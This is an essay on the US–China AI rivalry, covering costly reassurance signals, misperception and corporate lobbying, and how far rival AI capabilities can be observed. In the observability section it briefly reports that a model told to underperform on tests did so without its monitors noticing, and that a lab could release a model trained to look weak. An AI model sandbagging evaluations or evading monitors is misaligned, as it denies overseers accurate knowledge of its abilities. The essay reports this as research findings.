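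Most of the proposals concern the government, although companies build the models. The government can buy what the companies make, and foreign officials may not distinguish between the companies and the government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

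Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds, which differ in when the sender pays and whether good behaviour saves it anything.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, with damage to the country's reputation if it breaks the vow |
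| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Putting researchers and money into making AI systems follow rules on sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research year after year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some or all of the cost by behaving well | Placing assets in escrow with a third party, which keeps them if the United States attacks |

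The research is a weak signal because developers want obedient models anyway, so rivals would learn little from seeing them fund it. The vow is also weak, because a president gives up almost nothing by making it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefited. Foreign governments normally punish a country that cheats by refusing to deal with it in future, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need them.

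In what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, a signal has to restrain the United States after it has gained enormous power, when losses that seem large today may seem trivial. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it.

### What it costs to stop an aggressor pretending

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game between two countries. One is about to gain a decisive advantage, and the other can still attack first. The leading country knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war now. An aggressive leader would gain 100 by using its advantage to dominate the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. If neither side ever attacks, both get zero.

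Suppose the leading country can promise restraint and accept a penalty for breaking its word. If the penalty is 60, an aggressive leader will make the promise, wait until it has the advantage, and then attack, for a net gain of 40. If the penalty is 100, it gains nothing by breaking the promise. It still makes the promise, because otherwise the rival would attack and the leader would lose 20. The rival is therefore safe even though it cannot tell whether the leader is aggressive.

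For the promise to reveal the leader's intentions, an aggressive leader would have to refuse to make it and accept a war instead. Two conditions must hold:

1. Making the promise and breaking it must be at least as bad as the war. The penalty must therefore be at least 120, which leaves the aggressor with a loss of 20 or more after it collects its prize of 100.
2. Making the promise and keeping it must also be at least as bad as the war. This could happen if the aggressor is convinced that a rival it leaves alone will catch up and become dangerous. Without such a fear, it would make the promise and live with it.

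The required penalty grows with the prize.

| Gain from domination | Penalty at which an aggressor keeps its promise, if leaving its lead unused costs it nothing | Penalty at which an aggressor stops imitating, if leaving its lead unused is at least as bad as war |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 200 | 200 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,020 |

As the prize grows, the penalty needed to outweigh it grows by the same amount. If a decisive advantage is worth as much as its believers say, damage to a country's reputation will be far too small a penalty.

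Sunk costs fail as signals of intentions even when the prize is modest. A restrained leader will spend at most 20 to avoid a war that would cost it 20, and an aggressive leader will spend the same amount because it expects to gain 100 afterwards. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Kydd's condition does not hold here, since the aggressive leader gains more from being trusted than the restrained one does.

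Reducible costs are more promising because they impose a material loss that does not depend on anyone's disapproval. Money in escrow might matter less to a country that AI had made vastly richer, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. They also suggest housing American AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked someone. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike two targets at once.

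### Removing the option to attack

A country facing a penalty can still attack if it is willing to accept the penalty. Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make an attack by the leading country very difficult or impossible. A developer might build AI that cannot design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or AI that has those skills but refuses to use them against another country even when its operator insists. As a modest first step, developers could include respect for sovereignty in their model specifications, the documents that set out how they intend their models to behave.

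A real guarantee would be much harder. Users often get AI systems to do things that the developers tried to prevent. Rivals would need to know that the guarantee works in every model they can see and that no powerful model exists in secret. AI that refuses to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

AI helps to build newer AI, so each model would also have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. Researchers would then find it harder to correct a model's goals, an ability many consider essential for safety, and a badly chosen principle could become as permanent as a good one.

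A government could instead build the limits into its weapons. Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler the idea of active shields, which are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. But the owner might fake an attack to unlock them, or an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its own location. Another proposal is to cut power automatically to crucial American military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything so drastic today.

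### If intentions change after power arrives

Realists object that even when a signal of intentions is perfectly believable, those intentions can change. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem and add that a rival may expect power itself to cause the change. No official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive advantage would bring, so a rival has no record to use in predicting how an official with that power would behave.

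How much doubt a rival can tolerate depends on what it would lose by going to war now and what it would lose if a leader with a decisive advantage attacked it later. If those losses are 20 and 200, the rival should hold off only if it thinks the chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive is 10 percent (20/200) or lower. If it would lose 1,000 in the later attack, the limit falls to 2 percent. Few people would claim to be that sure of a foreign government's future character.

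This objection defeats signals that reveal only what the present leaders want. It is weaker against penalties, which would also apply to their successors. If the penalty for breaking a promise outweighs what an aggressive government could gain, it matters little who wins the next election, unless the winners value domination more than the people who set the penalty expected. But a rival that relies on such a penalty is relying on limits to what the leading country can gain by breaking its promise, rather than on anyone's intentions, so the argument partly returns to capabilities.

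Patell and Guest's more conventional proposals would make it harder for a single leader to act on a change of heart. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike and close the loopholes that let presidents delay telling it about covert operations. The wording would matter, since a bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-run strike might meet neither condition. Presidents could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, although they might change too. Regular diplomacy would at least give rivals up-to-date evidence of what American leaders want.

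Restraint may not have to last forever. If rivals expect to catch up within a few years, they need confidence only for that long.

### Why a rival's uncertainty helps

The rival described so far is certain that a decisive advantage is coming. A real government would doubt whether AI can provide one, and whether the United States would get it. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make reassurance much easier, because each one lowers the rival's estimate of the danger before the United States has done anything to reassure it.

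Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use it against China. The combined chance of disaster is 15 percent. If China would tolerate at most 10 percent, as in the earlier example, it has reason to attack. The United States could bring the total down to 9 percent by lowering China's estimate of the last chance, that it would use the advantage, from 50 percent to 30. If China were certain of the first two, the United States would have to lower that estimate to 10 percent.

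Reassurance can also backfire by raising a rival's other estimates. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes that use AI, but they acknowledge that this might lead rivals to conclude that such weapons are close. If the announcement led China to put the chance of a decisive US advantage at 80 percent instead of 60, the total would rise back to 12 percent, cancelling the reassurance. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the announcement would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was near.

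## The case that perceptions and domestic interests decide

Patell and Guest's calculation starts from the odds that Chinese leaders put on the United States gaining a decisive advantage. Two officials who read the same announcement may estimate those odds very differently. Some scholars think such subjective judgments drive arms races. In their view, leaders respond to an image of the rival that depends as much on their own beliefs, the agencies that brief them and the companies that lobby them as on the rival itself.

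Perceptions matter because no leader has direct access to a rival's capabilities or intentions. The view that perceptions and domestic interests decide is distinctive only if people misjudge a rival in a direction that one could have predicted from their own beliefs or interests.

### Why leaders see what they expect

Jervis (1968) argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that decision-makers tend to fit new information into theories they already hold. He drew on an experiment in which psychologists showed participants some playing cards with the colours swapped, such as black diamonds. Participants took longer to recognise these than ordinary cards, and sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. After spotting one odd card, they found others much more quickly.

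Jervis thought that fitting new evidence to existing beliefs could be rational. A scientist who dropped a good theory at every odd measurement would make no progress, and a statesman also has to allow for the chance that a rival is trying to deceive him. Churchill was right about Hitler and Chamberlain was wrong, but Jervis found little difference in how they reasoned, since each man fitted every German move into his own hypothesis.

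Still, he thought people err more often by clinging to an established view than by giving it up too readily. Officials can explain away contrary evidence more easily when it arrives bit by bit than when a lot arrives at once. By that reasoning, a Chinese lab that improved its models gradually would alarm Washington less than one that made the same improvement in a single release.

Organisations also have a stake in certain images. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA in the 1950s, claimed that the agency could avoid bending facts because it was not tied to any particular military hardware. Jervis replied that the CIA had developed a view of the Cold War in which espionage and subversion mattered a great deal, and that it would lose its special place in government if that view were wrong.

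### How leaders and intelligence services judge an adversary

In the article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and the book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. She studied British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American assessments of the Soviet Union by the Carter administration, as relations worsened in the late 1970s, and by the Reagan administration in his second term. For the article, she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

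| Explanation | What observers use to judge intentions |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | The adversary's armed forces, especially big changes such as a one-sided cut |
| Behaviour | Costly acts other than arming, such as leaving a foreign war or joining a binding organisation |
| Selective attention | Whatever the observer's beliefs, needs and job make salient |

Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two. Intelligence services gave priority to the adversary's weapons, which they spend much of their time counting and know well. Political leaders relied more on their own theories and on vivid information, particularly their impressions from meeting the other side. After his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who could be relied upon once he had given his word.

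This is a problem for anyone who hopes to reassure a rival with costly signals. Officials with the same starting beliefs would learn the same thing from the same signal if they simply weighed the evidence, but Yarhi-Milo expects some to learn nothing, because the signal is too dull or conflicts with a theory they already favour. Hawks can dismiss a real concession as a trick or a sign of economic trouble, as some might have done with Gorbachev's troop cuts.

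If she is right, a government can contain both analysts who reason mainly from capabilities and a president who trusts his personal impression of the other leader. But her article is about how people judge intentions. It does not establish whether those judgements were correct or whether they determined how much their governments spent on weapons.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the intelligence agencies all expected a Soviet build-up, but their forecasts varied widely. The table compares those forecasts with the estimates of September 1961.

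| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

The September figures count launchers, some of which could fire more than once. They came after American satellites had begun photographing the Soviet Union. According to a CIA essay (1975), photographs, intercepted communications and secret sources together closed the information gap in late 1961. The new estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was that the first Soviet ICBM was probably too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so Moscow had built only a few while it worked on a better one. Most of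 its other missiles could reach Europe but not the United States.

The forecasters had some excuse, since Soviet propaganda had worked hard to suggest a large ICBM force. A state that prepares for the worst would also expect to overestimate sometimes. But uncertainty alone doesn't explain why some services gave higher estimates than others. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own ICBMs, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. The Air Force held out for a higher number even after the September estimate, though it did have the argument that the first Soviet missile had performed well and had been available early.

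The United States continued its build-up despite the new evidence. In March 1961 Kennedy had asked Congress to increase the planned fleet of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and to expand the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963) reported no sign that Moscow was trying to match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons. By 1967 the United States had 41 Polaris submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

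If Soviet capability had been driving American plans, those plans should have shrunk when the estimate did. Kennedy's promises and the armed services' demands plausibly explain why they didn't. But planners also had to think about the missiles the Soviet Union might build next, and according to the September estimate, 100 or even 150 new launchers a year were feasible from about 1963. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He had also kept the Minuteman force well below what the Air Force wanted, so the lower estimate may have limited the build-up without stopping it.

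The agencies were right about some things. In September 1961 they still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, and a later estimate in the State Department's records put the force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. By then, though, Moscow was facing a large American build-up that the missile gap had helped to create. The number of launchers alone does not show whether Moscow was carrying out an old plan or responding to this new threat.

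### How American companies promoted a race with China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the AI race also began largely as an American story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper he wrote with Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. It dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The evidence is mainly testimony, advertisements, lobbying papers and government contracts, which show what companies said about China and what they were asking for at the time.

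| Speaker | Claim about China | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | American companies would fall behind it if rules restricted facial recognition | Lighter regulation |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | It was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
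| A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A California bill requiring safety tests would let it take the lead | The bill's defeat |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 30 mentions, with at least one in every policy proposal | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. An American official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

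Executives have also used the race to support different policies. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes an event at which Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that exports of the most advanced chips should stay controlled but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Both may have been sincere, but each recommended what would help their own company, since export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and AMD makes money from the chips it can export.

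The campaign has also reached the public. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by tech figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. According to People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, the rate was about $5,000 per TikTok video. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which has an interest in publicising the story.

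It is harder to show that any of this changed policy. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials who favour regulating AI change their position when he mentions China, according to Responsible Statecraft. Hashim told the same outlet that experienced lobbyists talk about China because it works. But it may work because officials already feared China, in which case their fear explains the lobbying. Some influential advocates of chip controls also had no product to sell and came from think tanks whose funders worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

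### What China seems to want from AI

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him. Transformer compares that story with Chinese policy:

- The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population.
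- The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.
- The country's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity.
- Beijing has not brought the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, say they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money to do it. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AI will need a body so it can learn about the physical world.

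This is good evidence of what China has said and funded, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it could choose freely. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that relying entirely on computing power would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital. With more chips, China might behave more like the United States. The Chinese government also wrote these plans before Anthropic announced Mythos, and by September its minister of state security was calling for a nationwide mobilisation of resources.

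### A self-serving claim can still be true

A company that profits from fear of China may still be correct in its warnings. Transformer accepts that some advocates have legitimate concerns, and China's State Council declared its own AI ambitions in its 2017 plan, so American lobbyists did not invent them.

Chinese capability also rose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that officials and companies invoke the race to get rid of safety rules, but it also reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes China as the principal American competitor in AI and credits its progress under export controls partly to models that need less computing power. Transformer quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution on how China's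 priorities differ, but Capelouto reports that Chan also told Congress that the United States cannot dismiss China's technological ambitions. In a review of writing on an "AI cold war", however, Yujia He and Richard Heeks found critics who say the idea overstates what Chinese AI can do.

The missile gap is therefore an imperfect comparison, because most of the Soviet missiles did not exist, while the Chinese models do. The quality of those models is evidence that China is a strong competitor, but not that it is racing for superintelligence in order to dominate the world, which is the claim Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel forced to race if the American account takes hold, so the account could become true even if it is false now.

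### The same facts in Washington and Beijing

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained on a weakened Nvidia chip designed to comply with American export controls. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how people in China and the United States discussed the model. A US House committee treated it as evidence that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, treated it as evidence that the controls had failed and had pushed Chinese firms to innovate. As Jervis would expect, each side found support for what it already believed, although both could be partly right.

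Liu and Widder also describe a circle in which talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of a race. American officials argued that R1 made it more urgent to build data centres faster, even though the model needed much less computing power than experts had assumed, which might have weakened the case for building more.

Chinese commentators were just as quick to find a hidden motive when Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* concluded that American companies wanted to preserve their market dominance. It noted that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and that the company was still buying huge amounts of computing power. A hostile image of America might explain this reading, but so might caution about a promise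 that had so far required no sacrifice. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made much the same accusation, which suggests that the suspicion doesn't depend on a hostile image of America.

### Telling this view from the other two

Evidence for this view has to show people reacting differently to the same rival, or in the same way after the rival has changed. If agencies in the same government see the same intelligence and their estimates still follow their budget interests, as in the missile gap, the rival cannot be the whole explanation. If the rival's capabilities or intentions were driving the estimates, better information should bring them together. The Air Force lowered its figures for Soviet missiles in 1961, but its estimate remained the highest.

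Cases in which an actor's interests changed can help test whether those interests drive its response to a rival. In 2016, Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in a publicity stunt to win over the Chinese government. In 2018, when Facebook was trying to fend off regulation at home, he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors. But China had published its AI plan in between, so Facebook's changed interests may not be the only explanation. Similarly, the Biden and Trump administrations faced much the same China and took different approaches to selling it chips, but their officials also disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, which may explain some of the difference.

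Jervis advised decision-makers to decide in advance what evidence would count against their beliefs. An official who says China is racing for superintelligence could name the signs that would show otherwise, such as China continuing to fail to pool its computing power. If those signs appeared and the official's recommendations stayed the same, it would be fair to suspect that China was not the reason for them.

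## How much of a rival's AI capability can be seen

Outsiders have some chance of finding out whether China is pooling its computing power, because chips and data centres are physical and countable. It is harder to find out what the models trained on them can do.

Observability is how accurately and how soon an outsider can learn an actor's capabilities or behaviour. It varies a great deal among four things a government may want to know about a rival's AI:

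- its inputs, such as chips, power and data centres;
- what its released models can do;
- what its unreleased models can do;
- what people use the models for.

### Chips, power and data centres

Inputs such as data centres can give early warning of a rival's capability, because satellites can photograph them before anyone has trained a model there. The chips inside are harder to count. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States has dedicated to AI more than five million GPUs, the processors that run most AI. They call the figure rough even though they work at OpenAI, one of the largest buyers of GPUs, so a foreign government probably can't estimate it much more precisely.

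Even an exact count of a rival's chips would be an imperfect guide to its AI capability. More computation has reliably produced better models, and the largest today took more than ten billion times as much to train as the largest of 2010. But a lab that learns to train the same model with a quarter of the computation gains as much as one that quadruples its chips, with no visible change to its buildings. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) notes that such efficiency improvements are hard to quantify because no single measure of performance exists. They contributed to the success of DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials in 2025.

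A model's ability also depends on how much computation it gets when someone uses it. Since late 2024 developers have let models reason at length before answering, and Pruet and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to know what a model can do. A model that fails a task after reasoning briefly may succeed if it reasons for longer. A government could therefore use chips that normally serve customers to give one model far more time on a military problem, without building anything new.

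### Models that outsiders can test

Testing is easiest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the model and run it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. This suggests that GLM-5.2 trailed the US models by about six months overall and four in cybersecurity.

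CAISI estimates such gaps by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so the chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit many models' results on many tasks, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May, CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, the DeepSeek model should succeed about 7 percent of the time. American models had reached the DeepSeek model's level about eight months earlier.

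The research group Epoch AI makes similar estimates, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI (2026) estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for cybersecurity. These figures are a fair guide to the gap between China and the United States because, as Interconnects AI notes, the open models people discuss now all come from China.

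| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results, reported by CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on tests DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open and closed models | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
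| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed models, in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview 93 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 42 and 80 on a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language. Old tests can become too easy to separate good models from better ones, and developers may train on public questions, intentionally or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones.

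Developers have an interest in choosing tests that flatter their own models. CAISI, as an American agency, might also prefer to find American models ahead, but it committed to its list of tests for DeepSeek before seeing the results. Some of those tests are private, so outsiders cannot rerun them and have to take part of the finding on trust. Chan told Congress that China's best models trail by "several months or more", and the evidence does not support a much more precise estimate.

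A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when instructed to underperform on tests, could do so without its monitors noticing. A lab that wanted to look weak could in principle release a model trained to underperform, though this would give its customers a reason to choose a competitor's model.

### Models still inside the laboratory

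The deployment lag is the time between when a developer has a capability internally and when outsiders can see it. Anthropic has published enough about Mythos Preview to date the stages of this lag. Staff could use an early version from 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Nolan (2026) revealed the model's existence after Anthropic accidentally left descriptions of it in a public data store. Most people could try a model of this class only when Anthropic released Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

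| Date in 2026 | What outsiders could learn | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | A more capable model existed | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic's account of its abilities and test results | 42 |
| 9 June | How a model of this class performs in general use | 105 |

The full lag was somewhat longer, because the model acquired its abilities during training, before staff began using it. Some outsiders learned of these abilities sooner than others, since Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and a few customers were trying it by the time of the leak.

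Some models are never released. Outsiders know about one internal system, which Anthropic calls Model 2, because the company chose to describe it in a risk report in August. *Anthropic Risk Report* (TheZvi, 2026) describes it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff use it heavily for coding and generating data, but that the company has no plans to release it.

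Anthropic also admitted that it was less sure of its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models. A spy who stole those test results would learn little about how much stronger Model 2 is.

Safety precautions probably lengthen the lag before outsiders see the capabilities that worry rivals most. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what it calls the Critical level of cyber capability, in restricted internal use before opening it to more staff and then to the public. Outsiders had some warning about Astra, since Axios reported in mid-August, about three weeks before the model came out, that OpenAI was slowing the release because it could not rule out Critical-level cyber skills.

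The lag also makes the measured gap between the two countries less accurate, because that gap is based on release dates. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one released six months earlier. If the American lab used its model internally for six weeks before release and the Chinese lab released its own at once, the real gap is about seven and a half months. If instead the Chinese lab waited six weeks and the American lab released at once, the real gap is about four and a half months.

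### What people use the models for

A foreign government can learn least about how a rival uses its AI. Hickey finds civilian and military AI hard to tell apart at all four stages he compares: the inputs, the model's capabilities, the applications built on the model, and how people deploy them. The same computing power can model the climate or simulate a war. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could help battlefield medics decide whom to treat first, and one that answers customers' questions could sort intelligence reports.

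A general AI model is easy to convert to military use. A state turning a car factory into a tank factory would need new machinery and time, which would give its neighbours a chance to notice. An army can start using a commercial language model with far less visible preparation. Connecting AI to weapons still takes engineering and testing, so Hickey expects military and civilian uses to be easier to tell apart where conversion is slow and expensive. He also thinks AI might help governments tell them apart by finding patterns in large amounts of data, though it could equally flood governments with false information.

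Open weights make it easier to see what a model can do but harder to see how it is used. The developer of a closed model runs it on computers it controls, so it can monitor what customers do. OpenAI, for example, monitors every use of Astra in which the model operates tools. But when CAISI ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, the developer, Z.ai, had no usage records to inspect. A Chinese or American army unit could run the model just as privately.

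### False alarms and missed advances

AI Frontiers considered in August 2025 what poor observability would mean for MAIM, under which states must notice a dangerous project in time to sabotage it. A state might raise a false alarm. American analysts could see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or a state might miss a real advance, such as a powerful new model design, and find out only when its rival was dominant. There are four reasons to expect such errors:

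1. Governments may watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are easier to track than new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which may matter as much.
2. Progress may come in bursts. A lab could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's analysts had worked out what happened.
3. Development is spread out. At least a dozen American labs work on frontier models, some across several sites, and allied countries have a few more.
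4. Spying can make matters worse. A spy who learns how far a lab has got may also learn how to copy its work, so the lab's government cannot tell monitoring from theft. It may respond with more secrecy or with false information that makes its progress look slower.

A mild false alarm followed in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported alarm in Washington that the model might rival the best American systems. A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot was not yet due to publish the weights, and the testers could run only a few evaluations. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed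 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved turning software flaws into attacks, K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

The alarm did have some basis, because K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, a user with enough chips to try twenty times would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so repeated attempts would be riskier in a real network. Even so, an average score can understate what a state with plenty of computing power could do.

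The testers could correct first impressions within a week because Moonshot had released the model. They could not have done this with a model kept inside the company. At the present pace, a delay of one to three weeks is small compared with a gap of several months, but even a week would be too slow in the most extreme scenario AI Frontiers discusses, in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days.

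The number of labs seems a less serious obstacle, because a government worried about being overtaken can concentrate on the few leaders. Interconnects AI counts three in the United States: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A lab that nobody was watching closely could still surprise the government.

### What Washington and Beijing can see of each other

Washington can examine China's released models more thoroughly than Beijing can examine America's. American officials can download Chinese weights and run any test they like. The leading American models are closed. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies and Washington's June licensing order make some of them even harder for Beijing to examine.

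A Chinese tester who got around these barriers would also face the models' safeguards. Fable 5 passes certain high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a tester who asked it to write a cyberattack might be measuring Opus 4.8 instead. CAISI had access to versions of American models with these system-level safeguards switched off. On its test of building attacks from known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent, which gives some idea of how much an outsider could underestimate a model of the Mythos class.

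China can probably see more inside American AI labs than the United States can see inside Chinese ones. In 2025 AI Frontiers called security at American labs "shockingly lax" and said Chinese labs were much harder to infiltrate, because the Chinese state can watch its own people and organisations with few restrictions. American companies also publish long accounts of their models, and journalists report their plans. China's advantage may be shrinking, as OpenAI now encrypts saved versions of Astra and limits who can access them. Both countries keep secret what their spies have learned, so outsiders can compare only the spies' opportunities.

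Each government therefore depends on information its rival could withhold. Washington would lose its best evidence of what Chinese models can do if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights. If American companies published less and guarded their labs better, Beijing would have to infer more from chips, rumours and whatever its testers could learn from restricted models.

### Whether capabilities are easier to read than intentions

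*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* seems too pessimistic about released models when it argues that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. The independent estimates for 2026 all put American models ahead of China's overall, by about four to eight months. That is precise enough for many decisions, and anyone who doubts an estimate for an open model can run more tests.

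Nobody can test a country's intentions in this way. The same article and Chan express doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, but they rely on plans and conduct that China could change. When a model is available to test, realists are right that its capabilities are easier to judge than its owner's intentions.

A rival government is less able to judge unreleased models such as Model 2 than released ones, because it depends largely on what the developer chooses to disclose. It cannot safely assume that a silent lab has nothing to disclose.

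## Whether seeing more slows a race

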